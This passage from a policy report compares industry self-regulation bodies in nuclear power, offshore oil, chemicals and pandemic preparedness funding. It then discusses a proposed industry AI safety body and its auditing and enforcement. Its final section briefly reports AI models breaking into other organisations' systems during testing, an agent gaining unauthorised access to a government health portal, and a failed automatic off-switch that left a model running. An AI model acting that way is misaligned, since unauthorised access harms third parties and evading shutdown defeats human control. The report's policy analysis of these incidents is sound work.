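Peer review had also reached Japan through WANO, which now covers almost every commercial nuclear plant in the world. It works through regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo and, like INPO, keeps its reports confidential. TEPCO was a member, so it had access to peer review from two bodies before the tsunami.

After Fukushima, WANO accepted that its reviews had been too narrow. They had focused on how well staff ran a plant day to day and paid much less attention to whether the plant could survive an extreme event. In October 2011 WANO's members agreed to extend the reviews to emergency preparedness, the handling of severe accidents, spent fuel storage and some design issues. They also agreed to review plants more often and to make the regional centres' work more consistent.

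These changes affect what the reviews cover more than how binding they are. No international regulator can close a plant that ignores WANO, so the consequences depend on each country's regulator and insurers.

### Offshore oil after Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 a blowout at a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killed 11 workers. The government then suspended deepwater drilling for all companies, so oil firms, like nuclear operators, had reason to worry about one another's mistakes. In January 2011 the presidential commission that investigated the spill urged the industry to create a safety institute modelled on INPO and working alongside government inspectors.

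The commission did not expect the model to transfer easily. American nuclear utilities mostly did not compete with one another and ran few reactor designs, whereas oil companies compete directly and guard their technology. Offshore operations are also split among more companies, since a well's owner hires others to drill it and do much of the specialised work. The commission insisted that the new institute be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbying organisation, because that organisation had a record of opposing stricter safety rules.

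The industry created the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, but set it up inside the American Petroleum Institute. The centre shares lessons from incidents and approves the firms that audit its members' safety management systems. Federal rules require offshore operators to have such systems and submit to audits, so the government supports part of the centre's work. But membership is voluntary, and the centre lacks INPO's resident expertise and private ranking of companies.

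The centre publishes annual summaries of its members' incidents and audit results, without company names. Like the chemical association's figures, they cover only members, so they can't show whether the centre has reduced the risk of another blowout. There seems to be no study of offshore drilling comparable to King and Lenox's.

### Which conditions matter

The table sets the bodies against seven conditions that might explain INPO's record. Several entries involve judgment, particularly those on shared fate.

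| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care | JANTI (Japan, 2005–12) | WANO | Center for Offshore Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Strong | Moderate, mainly through reputation | Strong | Strong | Moderate |
| Expert inspectors | Yes | Outside auditors from 2005 | Peer reviewers | Yes | Outside auditors |
| Penalties | Suspension, never used by 2007 | Expulsion, no known case | None known | Weak | Weak |
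| Regulator behind the body | Strong | Regulates the industry but does not enforce the codes | Weak | Depends on the country | Requires audits |
| Insurance leverage | Yes | None known | None known | Depends on the country | None known |
| Full membership | All operators | Minority of companies, majority of output | Wide | Almost all operators | Partial |
| Separation from lobbying | Largely | No | Partial | Largely | No |
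| Result | Fewer unplanned outages, cause uncertain | No fall in pollution, early fall in accidents | Did not prevent Fukushima | Widened its reviews after Fukushima | Not established |

INPO differs from the other bodies in having both a strong regulator behind it and an insurer that uses its findings. Unlike the chemical and oil bodies, it also keeps its distance from lobbying. Shared fate, expert inspectors and wide membership do not set it apart, since the other nuclear bodies had all three.

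King and Lenox reached a similar view when they compared Responsible Care with INPO. They borrowed Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and suggested that self-regulation needs sanctions from "informed outsiders", people who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in protecting it. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes use the threat of government regulation or pressure from campaign groups, check compliance impartially and have a forum for changing their rules. The NRC may also explain INPO's other strengths, since utilities that expect the regulator to act on their failures have a reason to pay for good inspectors and listen to them.

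Five bodies are too few to show which conditions matter. Even if each condition were simply present or absent, seven conditions could combine in 128 ways, and the table covers only five bodies. Because INPO is the only fairly clear success, any feature unique to it would fit the pattern equally well, including its navy leadership or the fact that its members sold electricity in separate territories. The bodies also had different jobs, so lower toxic emissions, fewer unplanned outages and the absence of a meltdown don't measure the same thing.

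Luck also affects the comparison. If the lining at Davis-Besse had burst in 2002, INPO might now appear in the table as a body that gave a plant its top rating shortly before a meltdown. JANTI faced one of the largest earthquakes ever recorded. Even if it had had INPO's powers, a review of daily operations might not have led TEPCO to build better defences against the tsunami.

The comparisons within Responsible Care deserve more weight than the comparison between industries, because they compare members with non-members in the same business. They suggest that codes and auditors do little to change costly behaviour when members face no penalty for failing to comply. That supports the explanation based on penalties and a strong regulator, though nobody has tested it by adding penalties to a programme like Responsible Care and measuring what changed.

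## Budget records: why pandemic preparedness shrank

American states rely heavily on federal money to prepare for epidemics. The two main grant programmes, one for health departments and one for groups of hospitals, both began after the attacks of 2001. Adjusted for inflation, the hospital programme's budget is about a third of its 2003 level, and the health department grants have probably lost more than half their value since 2006. But INPO's income has also fallen in real terms over the past decade, so the two histories don't differ simply because an industry kept paying and a government stopped.

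### Two programmes that followed the anthrax letters

Before 2001, separate teams dealt with outbreaks, toxic exposures and hurricanes. President Clinton pushed for a medical stockpile in 1998, reportedly after reading a novel about bioterrorism, according to *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19*. After the 11 September attacks and several deaths soon afterwards from anthrax sent through the post, Congress passed the Bioterrorism Act of 2002 almost unanimously, and large sums followed.

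The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, funds 62 health departments through its Public Health Emergency Preparedness programme (PHEP). These serve the 50 states, four large cities or counties, and eight territories and associated states. The money pays for laboratory testing, disease tracking and emergency planning, according to the advocacy group Trust for America's Health in *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (2026). The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), another part of the federal health department, runs the Hospital Preparedness Program, which pays local groups of hospitals, ambulance services and public agencies to plan and train together.

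The health department grants rose and fell unevenly in their first years. *Public Health Preparedness*, a CDC report that lists awards by state, gives Alabama $14.9 million in 2002, $15.6 million in 2003 and $13.0 million in 2007. Arizona's award rose from $16.4 million in 2002 to $19.9 million in 2006. *Strengthening US Public Health Preparedness and Response Operations* dates the national peak to 2006, just after Congress added money for pandemic influenza following a bird flu scare, and reports that funding has fallen 40 percent since. If the paper was comparing the peak with awards like those of 2017, the peak was about $1 billion, or $1.6 billion in 2025 dollars.

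The table follows both programmes, in millions of dollars. The columns in 2025 dollars adjust for consumer prices and are approximate.

| Fiscal year | Latest shock | Health department grants | In 2025 dollars | Hospital programme | In 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Anthrax letters, 2001 | – | – | 515 (budget) | 900 |
| 2013 | H1N1 influenza, 2009 | 584 (awards) | 810 | 332 (awards) | 460 |
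| 2017 | Ebola, 2014 | 612 (awards) | 800 | – | – |
| 2020 | Covid-19 | 611 (awards, without territories) | 760 | 275.5 (budget) | 340 |
| 2024 | Covid-19 | 654 (awards) | 670 | 240 (awards) | 250 |
| 2025 | Covid-19 | 735 (budget) | 735 | 305 (budget) | 305 |
| 2026 | Covid-19 | 735 (budget) | – | 307 (budget) | – |
| 2027, requested | Covid-19 | 350 | – | 30 | – |

The 2013, 2017 and 2020 awards come from CDC's *FY2013 PHEP Funding*, *Public Health Emergency Preparedness Cooperative Agreement (PHEP) Program* and *All US States 2020*. The 2024 awards come from GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026). The latest budgets are in CDC's *FY 2027 CJ Detail Table* and ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026). The older hospital budgets are from *Reexamining Health-Care Coalitions in Light of COVID-19*.

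Budget lines cover costs beyond the main grant awards, so the apparent jump in health department money between 2024 and 2025 is probably a change of measure. The same applies to hospitals, whose grants stayed at $240 million from 2024 to 2026 within a larger budget line. Health department awards were 12 percent higher in cash terms in 2024 than in 2013, while prices rose by about 35 percent.

### Emergency money on top of a shrinking base

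Congress answered H1N1, Ebola and Covid-19 mostly with emergency money outside the regular grant programmes, while those programmes slowly lost value. The regular grants after 2009 don't show the jump and drop after each outbreak that the panic-and-neglect cycle suggests. Only the attacks of 2001 led to a lasting annual commitment.

The CARES Act of 2020 provided more than $130 billion in emergency funding to hospitals and other health care providers, about 470 times that year's hospital preparedness budget. According to *Reexamining Health-Care Coalitions*, such one-off payments usually produce a short-term spike in resilience, after which many of the gains disappear.

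Health departments can't easily use temporary money to hire permanent staff. Preparedness depends largely on people who know the local hospitals and have practised with them, and these people leave when the funding ends. Local health departments lost more than 51,000 jobs in the years after 2008, according to *Strengthening US Public Health Preparedness*. The recession must explain part of that loss, since local taxes also pay for these departments.

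### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

For 2026 the White House proposed ending the hospital grants and cutting the health department grants. ASPPH's *Public Health Infrastructure in Crisis*, summarising a Trust for America's Health report, gives the proposed cut to the health department grants as 52 percent. Congress kept both programmes at their 2025 level. The 2027 request repeats both proposals, with no money for the hospital grants and $350 million for health departments.

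Congress's decision did not guarantee that the money would arrive. In 2025 the health department released most of the hospital grants nearly three months late, according to Healthbeat's *White House calls this 9/11-era fund wasteful* (2025). In February 2026 four states sued the administration for withholding $600 million in public health grants, some of it for disease surveillance and emergency preparedness, as AVAC's *Global Health Watch* (2026) reported.

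Staff numbers fell faster than budgets. Trust for America's Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026) puts CDC's workforce in May 2026 about 28 percent below its level at the end of fiscal year 2024, although its funding was essentially flat. Partnership for Public Service's *The Cost of Cutting American Science* gives a similar drop of 26.7 percent from September 2024 to February 2026. ASPR's loss is less certain. Healthbeat cites a New York Times report that the agency had lost 81 percent of its employees in a year, but ASPR's budget request shows 734 full-time posts under its main management heading in each year from 2025 to 2027. Those may be funded posts that the agency has not filled.

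The second test of lasting vigilance covers both money and staff, and American pandemic preparedness shows why. Congress voted to keep funding the two programmes for 2026, but fewer people were left to run them.

### Money for other countries

The record outside the United States is similar. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent body that monitors the world's readiness for health emergencies, counted six new international public health emergencies in the past decade. *A World on the Edge* (2026), its report, finds that outbreaks are becoming more frequent and more damaging. In *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026), the board called for secure funding for preparedness and for the first days of a response. Governments had heard the same request after earlier outbreaks, and six years after Covid-19 began they still had not met it.

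The main new source of money after Covid-19 was the Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank has hosted since 2022. It gives grants to lower-income countries for laboratories, disease surveillance and health workers. Governments and foundations pay for it through voluntary pledges, so donors can let it run out of money without deciding to close it.

Investment in developing vaccines, treatments and tests for pandemics was still declining in 2024, according to the group that promotes the "100 Days Mission", a goal of having all three ready within 100 days of a new threat. Health Policy Watch's *Geopolitical risk is undermining global pandemic preparedness* also quotes the group's warning that large cuts to global health budgets in 2025 had disrupted development. The group wants more spending, but its account of the decline is consistent with the monitoring board's concerns.

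### INPO and the NTSB over the same years

ProPublica's *Institute Of Nuclear Power Operations* has collected INPO's tax filings back to 2011, and these can be compared with the preparedness grants. Nearly all of INPO's income comes from contributions, which is how it classes its members' dues and other payments.

| | 2013 | 2024 | Change in cash | Change after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health department grants (awards) | $584 million | $654 million | +12% | −17% |
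| Hospital grants (awards) | $332 million | $240 million | −28% | −46% |
| Contributions to INPO | $109.7 million | $112.3 million | +2% | −24% |

INPO's contributions fell further in real terms than the health department grants did. The number of reactors also fell, but contributions per reactor were still down by about a sixth. Pay for INPO staff below senior management dropped from $52.6 million to $48.2 million, or by roughly a third after inflation. This is less reassuring than the comparison with 2007, which suggested that INPO's real budget per reactor had held steady. Its spending evidently grew quickly between 2007 and 2013 and then eroded. Some of the growth followed the Fukushima accident of 2011, so INPO's funding may also have risen after an accident and then declined, though only mildly.

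The yearly figures are much steadier, though. INPO's revenue stayed between $103.7 million and $118.4 million throughout the period. In 2023 INPO spent $20.7 million more than it received, but it could draw on its reserves. A state health department whose federal grant is three months late often has no such reserves.

The NTSB's funding has done better. The agency spent about $92 million in 1997, in 2025 dollars, and Congress gave it $145 million for 2025. The White House asked for the same amount for 2026 (NTSB, *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request*, 2025). The NTSB's request for 2027 was $187 million, including $42 million in one-time money (NTSB, *FY2027 Budget Submission*, 2026). The best public guide to the Aviation Safety Reporting System's funding is the NASA contract worth up to $7.7 million a year, which shows the programme's size but not its trend.

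### Who pays

Annual appropriations don't explain why preparedness shrank, because the NTSB depends on the same kind of yearly vote in Congress and its budget grew. The White House that proposed halving the health department grants also proposed keeping the NTSB's regular budget flat. Funding from members was no guarantee against erosion either, as INPO's filings show.

The route money takes may matter more than its source. The NTSB spends most of its appropriation on its own investigators, and INPO collects dues directly from 22 members. Pandemic preparedness money passes from Congress to the health department, then to 62 recipients and often to local hospitals, and officials can delay it at each stage.

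### How often the danger shows itself

The rarity of pandemics is an appealing explanation for why preparedness shrank, but two facts count against it. The explanation is that flights and reactors produce faults and near misses every day, which constantly remind aviation and nuclear staff of what they are guarding against, while a legislator can easily serve for ten years without a pandemic.

Health departments have relied on the preparedness grants during hurricanes, wildfires and measles outbreaks, which happen much more often than pandemics, but the grants still shrank. Meanwhile, the government spends heavily on dangers that rarely appear. Project BioShield, which buys medicines and vaccines against 17 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, has $850 million in 2026, and the White House wants to give it $725 million in 2027 while ending the hospital grants. This suggests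 that budgets for frequent dangers are not better protected than budgets for rare ones.

Frequent events probably matter where somebody measures them. INPO and the NRC can compare nuclear plants by their number of unplanned reactor shutdowns. The federal health department has no comparable count for preparedness. It lists 15 capabilities for public health agencies and four for health care, such as large-scale testing for a new pathogen. In *Public Health Preparedness*, GAO found that the department does not collect or analyse information on whether states have these capabilities. States must complete 34 activities over five years to receive the department's grants, but they don't have to meet the capabilities.

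GAO also found that coordination had weakened. CDC and ASPR managed the two programmes jointly from 2012 to 2018 but now rely on informal monthly meetings without agendas. The department accepted GAO's recommendations. Until it carries them out, nobody can show Congress which abilities a cut would eliminate, and a state can fail the fourth test of lasting vigilance without outsiders knowing.

### Who bears the loss

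Utilities have a reason to fund INPO because an accident at one can hurt them all, while a member of Congress voting on a hospital grant has no such incentive. This explanation fits nuclear power well, but it fits the states less well.

States bear much of the loss from an epidemic because they run public hospitals, lose tax revenue and answer to voters. If that were enough to make them fund preparedness, they would have replaced federal money as it shrank. The thousands of jobs lost at local health departments suggest that they did not. The White House argues that states should pay for their own plans, but both Republican and Democratic states told KFF Health News that they could not readily do so.

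States may lack the money, since most must balance their budgets each year. Spillover is also a problem, because a virus that one state fails to detect spreads to its neighbours. Nuclear operators had the same problem and dealt with it through INPO and their mutual insurer. Health departments depend on one another as much as reactor owners do, but no state can inspect another's laboratories or charge it more for a poor result.

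### Who defends the budget

State officials, schools of public health and advocacy groups lobby for preparedness, and they probably helped persuade Congress to keep both programmes in 2026. They have been much less successful at getting the grants to rise with prices. Keeping a grant at $735 million avoids a fight, even though the money buys less every year.

A large membership doesn't by itself protect a programme. The Medical Reserve Corps has more than 260,000 volunteers in about 717 units, according to ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request Highlights*, and cost $6.2 million in 2026. The White House has twice proposed to end it. Volunteers across the country have little in common except the programme, and most would lose no income if it closed.

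Hospitals should be stronger allies, but shrinking grants weaken their interest. *Reexamining Health-Care Coalitions* points out that less money gives organisers less leverage to persuade hospital managers to take part. If managers stop sending people to meetings, fewer of them will complain about the next cut. The FAA's waiver gives pilots a reason to keep using ASRS. BioShield also has a concentrated group of supporters in its suppliers, who have few other customers for an anthrax treatment.

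This explanation fits more of the cases than the other three, but not all of them. INPO's members are highly organised, and they still let its income fall behind inflation.

### Influenza surveillance since 1952

The World Health Organization (WHO) set up a worldwide influenza surveillance network in 1952, and it is still running. Doctors and hospitals send samples to national laboratories, which identify the viruses and pass some of them to a few international reference centres, including one at CDC. Before each hemisphere's winter, experts use the results to recommend which strains the next vaccine should contain.

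Influenza returns every winter, so the network's staff always have work, and errors show up within months when a vaccine is poorly matched to the circulating virus. Vaccine makers also depend on the network's recommendations to know which strains to grow. Under a 2011 agreement, manufacturers that use the network pay WHO a yearly sum equal to about half the network's running costs. Governments pay for most of the laboratories.

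The American budget also keeps two influenza lines flat. CDC's line for influenza planning and response is $231.4 million in 2025, 2026 and the request for 2027, and ASPR's line for pandemic influenza is $308 million in all three years. These lines pay for much more than surveillance. Flat funding loses value each year, but it is still much better than the cuts proposed for state and hospital grants.

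The influenza programme has both frequent emergencies and an organised clientele, so it can't show which matters more. BioShield helps a little, since it has suppliers to defend it but almost no visible emergencies. Together, the two cases suggest that a programme lasts longer when somebody needs its product every year, whether or not the disaster it guards against ever comes, though two cases are very few to draw on. The influenza network also now faces a serious test. The United States, which runs one of its main reference centres, gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave WHO and is no longer a dependable member.

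### Where the comparison is unfair

Some pandemic preparedness programmes have grown. The 2027 request would raise ASPR's line for pandemic preparedness and biodefence from $2.4 million to $327 million, mainly to run a reserve of drug ingredients, and would leave the national stockpile at $938 million. ASPR's total request is still about 10 percent below its 2026 budget. The two grant programmes show what happened to state and hospital capacity, but the stockpile's funding history would look much better.

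INPO does one kind of work at 54 sites that all use similar technology. Its members contribute more than their dues, because they also lend it staff. The federal grants have to support laboratories, hospitals and emergency plans for the whole population, against dangers as different as an anthrax attack and a hurricane. None of the safety bodies has nearly as many tasks, so none allows a fair comparison.

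Pandemic preparedness is also harder to fund than INPO, whose budget needs only its board's consent. Preparedness funding requires a majority in Congress, a president willing to release the money and enough federal staff to distribute it.

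## What an industry-run AI safety body would need in order to last

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their AI models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open AI software, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its model Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta disclosed a similar case in August. Google's Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

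Most of these break-ins happened while the companies were testing the models' hacking skills. Other incidents affected governments. In September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, had gained unauthorised access to a government health statistics portal in June. *AI Round-Up* (2026), a digest by the law firm Fladgate, also describes an automatic off-switch that failed on 20 September, leaving the model running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

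This was a much milder shock than Three Mile Island. David Victor, a professor of public policy who sits on INPO's advisory board, wrote in the Los Angeles Times in September that none of the incidents so far was probably enough to prompt a serious self-regulatory system. He also warned against waiting for a worse incident, because by then there could be more companies to bring in.

### From a government-backed plan to a private one

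Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a new American watchdog on 14 July, a week before OpenAI's announcement. It would test the most advanced models and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis argued that AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain was probably only a few years away.

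Hassabis based his proposed body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms. Brokers fund FINRA, but the law requires firms that deal with the public to belong to it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. Under the plan, developers would submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later required for release in the United States. Most of the money would come from AI companies, and Fortune (2026) reported that the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

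His rivals wanted the government involved too. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted an FAA equivalent that could block releases from its first day. Sam Altman of OpenAI preferred an American-led international forum modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The White House drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for developers of the most advanced models, but the order stalled (The Information, *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes this to a lack of support inside the administration. 李 (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed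 the order. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards before the government did anything more.

The three companies went ahead without government oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported on 24 September that they hoped to launch SAFA by the end of the year or early in 2027. News coverage up to early December mentions no launch. INPO opened about nine months after Three Mile Island, so SAFA's pace is not slow by nuclear standards.

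According to 李, the working group has four tasks in mind for SAFA:

1. Support testing by third parties before a model's release.
2. Write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
3. Spell out how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made.
4. Accredit independent auditors.

The group had not decided whether SAFA would also test models itself or how companies would join. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small government office, does some testing, but some members doubted that it had the resources to do more. The group did not expect the first round of evaluations to cover Meta or many makers of open models, though SAFA could include them later if their models became capable enough.

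The people under discussion for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; and the investor David Friedberg. The possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who founded the AI testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ* (2026) says the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, but they may not have contacted the others.

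In a September essay, Amodei also called for independent evaluators with permanent access inside each company, common standards among developers and coordination between governments. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk endorsed it. In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and he called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He said voluntary action by individual companies would not be enough, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reported.

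One of two other existing arrangements is a White House accord that Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The signatories include Meta and Nvidia, whose chiefs had opposed the executive order, but the accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

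The other is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its early work included a research fund of just over $10 million and technical papers on how to probe models for weaknesses, according to its *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. A person who had worked with the forum told The Information that new bodies like it may not solve the problem, and that companies and policymakers sometimes set them up in response to public worry. The forum still exists, but the incidents of 2026 happened at three of its four founding companies, so its survival is weak evidence of vigilance.

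### Losses that members share

Nuclear operators can lose money from one another's accidents, partly through the retrospective premium. AI developers have begun to share losses too, mainly through regulation. On 10 November, Australia's government published recommendations from its review of the OpenAI agent in the health statistics portal. The same day, it announced plans for a new regulator and mandatory rules, with "significant penalties", for all frontier AI companies operating there, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Google and Anthropic would have to follow these rules, even though they came out of an incident involving OpenAI.

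Competition makes an industry-run body harder to sustain in AI. American utilities mostly did not compete with one another, but a business that loses trust in one company's AI model can buy a rival's. An accident at OpenAI might therefore win customers for Anthropic. Investors also seem untroubled. Anthropic had disclosed its own break-ins in July, yet on 19 November it completed the largest initial public offering on record, raising $81 billion. Its shares rose almost 16 percent on the day it announced the training delay. One day's trading proves little, but it gives no sign that investors punish caution.

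Zuckerberg argues that AI companies already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace without coordination. The chemical industry's record only partly supports him. Its Responsible Care programme seems to have reduced accidents for a time, but not pollution, which mainly harmed people living nearby. The AI break-ins also harmed outsiders, so a company's self-interest is a weaker safeguard against them. Before 1979, even utilities' strong interest in preventing a meltdown was not enough.

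Huang called the recent warnings about AI "irresponsible" and suggested they were part of a coordinated campaign, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Companies may well gain from making their products sound powerful. But Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI said anything about it, so the evidence for that danger does not depend on a developer's forecast.

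Liability insurance could tie the companies together more closely. No federal law requires frontier AI developers to carry it, and they have nothing like the nuclear industry's retrospective premium. If three developers had to split a second layer of coverage as large as the nuclear industry's, about $15 billion, each could owe $5 billion after a catastrophe at any of them. That would be about 6 percent of what Anthropic raised in November, enough to give each company's directors a reason to ask how the other two test their models.

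The main difficulty is that insurers have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base prices. Congress addressed the same problem for reactors with the liability limit, and a similar limit for AI companies would draw the same complaint that it is a subsidy.

### Every company that could harm the rest

Every licensed operator of a commercial American reactor belongs to INPO, and no one can run a reactor without a licence. Training an AI model requires no licence, so companies that stay out of SAFA could keep building models as capable as its members', and an accident at one of them could lead to new rules for everyone.

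Makers of open models are the hardest case. They publish the files that make a model work, so anyone can run it, change it and remove its safeguards. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can switch it off, but nobody can recall an open model after people have copied it. Inspection before release therefore matters more for open models than for closed ones, but many makers of open models would be outside SAFA's first round.

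Victor recommends starting with as small and focused a group of big firms operating in the United States as possible, then expanding. He points out that a few firms control most of the frontier market. The history of nuclear power gives this approach some support, because INPO began with American utilities and WANO came ten years later. But AI capabilities spread faster than reactors. Amodei wrote that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so even if every American company joined SAFA, Chinese developers could be selling similar models within about a year.

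A small club could also use safety rules to shield its members from competition. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He wrote that everyone agreed guardrails were needed and that the dispute was over who wrote them. His later conduct fits that position. In November Cohere signed the Paris call for AI safety and security alongside Anthropic, OpenAI and six governments, accepting some independent testing, as BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported. Google and Meta did not sign.

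Gomez's charge is persuasive because SAFA would write the benchmarks that decide which companies need evaluation. Three market leaders could set the threshold low enough to burden their smaller rivals, or high enough to leave out one another's cheaper products. Hassabis's plan for open-source representatives on the board would help, but it is unclear from reports whether SAFA has kept that idea.

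Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has a similar worry. Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety. Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and that this could look like "moat digging", or leading companies protecting their position.

Ferguson's suspicion is most reasonable when companies want to agree on the pace of development, since competitors that agree to release products more slowly may simply be limiting competition. Sharing reports of dangerous behaviour is much less likely to do that. SAFA could begin with incident reports and testing methods and leave any limit on pace to the government. CAST, the airline safety team, avoids some of the problem because the regulator takes part in its decisions, but SAFA's founders have given up on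 involving a regulator for now.

### Inspectors who know the work and can see it

INPO borrows experienced staff from one utility to inspect another. Victor thinks this was essential, and he warns that inexpert review "can be worse than nothing". He doubts that AI companies will lend their best engineers, because they would risk losing the people and their trade secrets. He proposes a permanent staff of well-paid specialists instead, and expects to find them among the many engineers worried about AI safety.

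Musk suggested that competing companies test one another's models before release, which is closer to INPO's method. Testers would only need to use the model, so the developer could keep its training methods secret. But answering some of the most important questions, such as whether staff ignored a warning, requires internal files and interviews.

METR has shown that outsiders can get that kind of access. Anthropic invited METR's researchers to review internal data and interview staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and they thought help from AI was a large part of the reason. The result was useful and not obviously flattering to Anthropic. But a company that dislikes an evaluator's findings need not invite it again.

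Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy regard access to companies' models as one of the main unsolved problems. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), they note that companies now grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. They propose multi-year agreements that tie a company's funding to access, including access to models it uses internally and has not released, so that it cannot quietly withdraw either one. By comparison, Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors can enter a plant even if the owner objected to their last report.

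Companies should not choose their own evaluators either. Chemical companies had to use outside auditors from 2005, and this made no measurable difference to emissions or accidents, though weak penalties may explain that better than the choice of auditor. According to The Decoder, Anthropic proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators to stop companies from picking the most lenient ones. SAFA could run such a system when it accredits auditors, but its founders would be the auditors' largest customers.

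SAFA's own appointments could create conflicts of interest too. If Barnes became its scientific adviser while METR remained an evaluator, she would be advising the body that accredited her own organisation. Christiano would be judging a company whose foundation he helps to govern. Experts with no ties to the industry are scarce, so banning everyone with ties might leave SAFA with weaker staff. It would lose much less expertise by keeping advisers out of decisions about their own organisations.

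AI inspectors also face a greater risk of espionage than INPO's ever did. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a body with early access to every leading model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Companies can cite that risk to limit access, either in good faith or as an excuse. Amodei proposes placing evaluators inside each company, which would leave less for a spy to steal from one place. Victor objects that embedded evaluators lack the necessary independence.

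### Consequences for ignoring a finding

SAFA's reported design is weakest on consequences for companies that ignore its warnings. INPO's warnings to Peach Bottom changed little until the NRC closed the plant, and utilities also have an insurer that reads INPO's reports. Stan notes that SAFA's enforcement powers have not been set out. SAFA would have no government supervisor, and none of the reports on it mentions insurers.

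FINRA is therefore a misleading model for SAFA in its current form. FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the industry because federal law backs its authority. Fortune points out that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. An executive order probably could not give SAFA the same authority without an act of Congress, so the stalled draft order may have proposed more than a president could do.

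Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, said in September, "We need binding international safety rules, not voluntary standards from the industry." The nuclear record partly supports him. Industry codes with no regulator behind them have a poor record when compliance is expensive, but binding rules alone did not prevent Three Mile Island. Victor's division of labour is a better answer to Sanders than a defence of voluntary standards. Victor says INPO's job is to learn about risks and spread the lessons, and that punishing companies is a separate job.

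Simpson, Ortega and Trager cite aviation and nuclear power as precedents for industry consortia. Both industries had regulators that could ground aircraft or shut down reactors, so they are weaker precedents for a consortium that relies only on its members' goodwill.

Victor thinks AI's biggest problem may be that the government can no longer make a credible threat, whoever is president. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, reported in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models without specifying its criteria. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the government can evidently stop a release, but companies cannot tell which failings would lead it to do so. The threat therefore gives them little reason to fix any particular problem. The NRC's power helped INPO because utilities knew roughly what would lead the NRC to use it.

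The November elections make federal legislation more likely, though not certain. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was reworking the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and to require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build their successors. The new version would override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. A new cross-party caucus of more than two dozen House members plans to help write AI bills and respond quickly to incidents.

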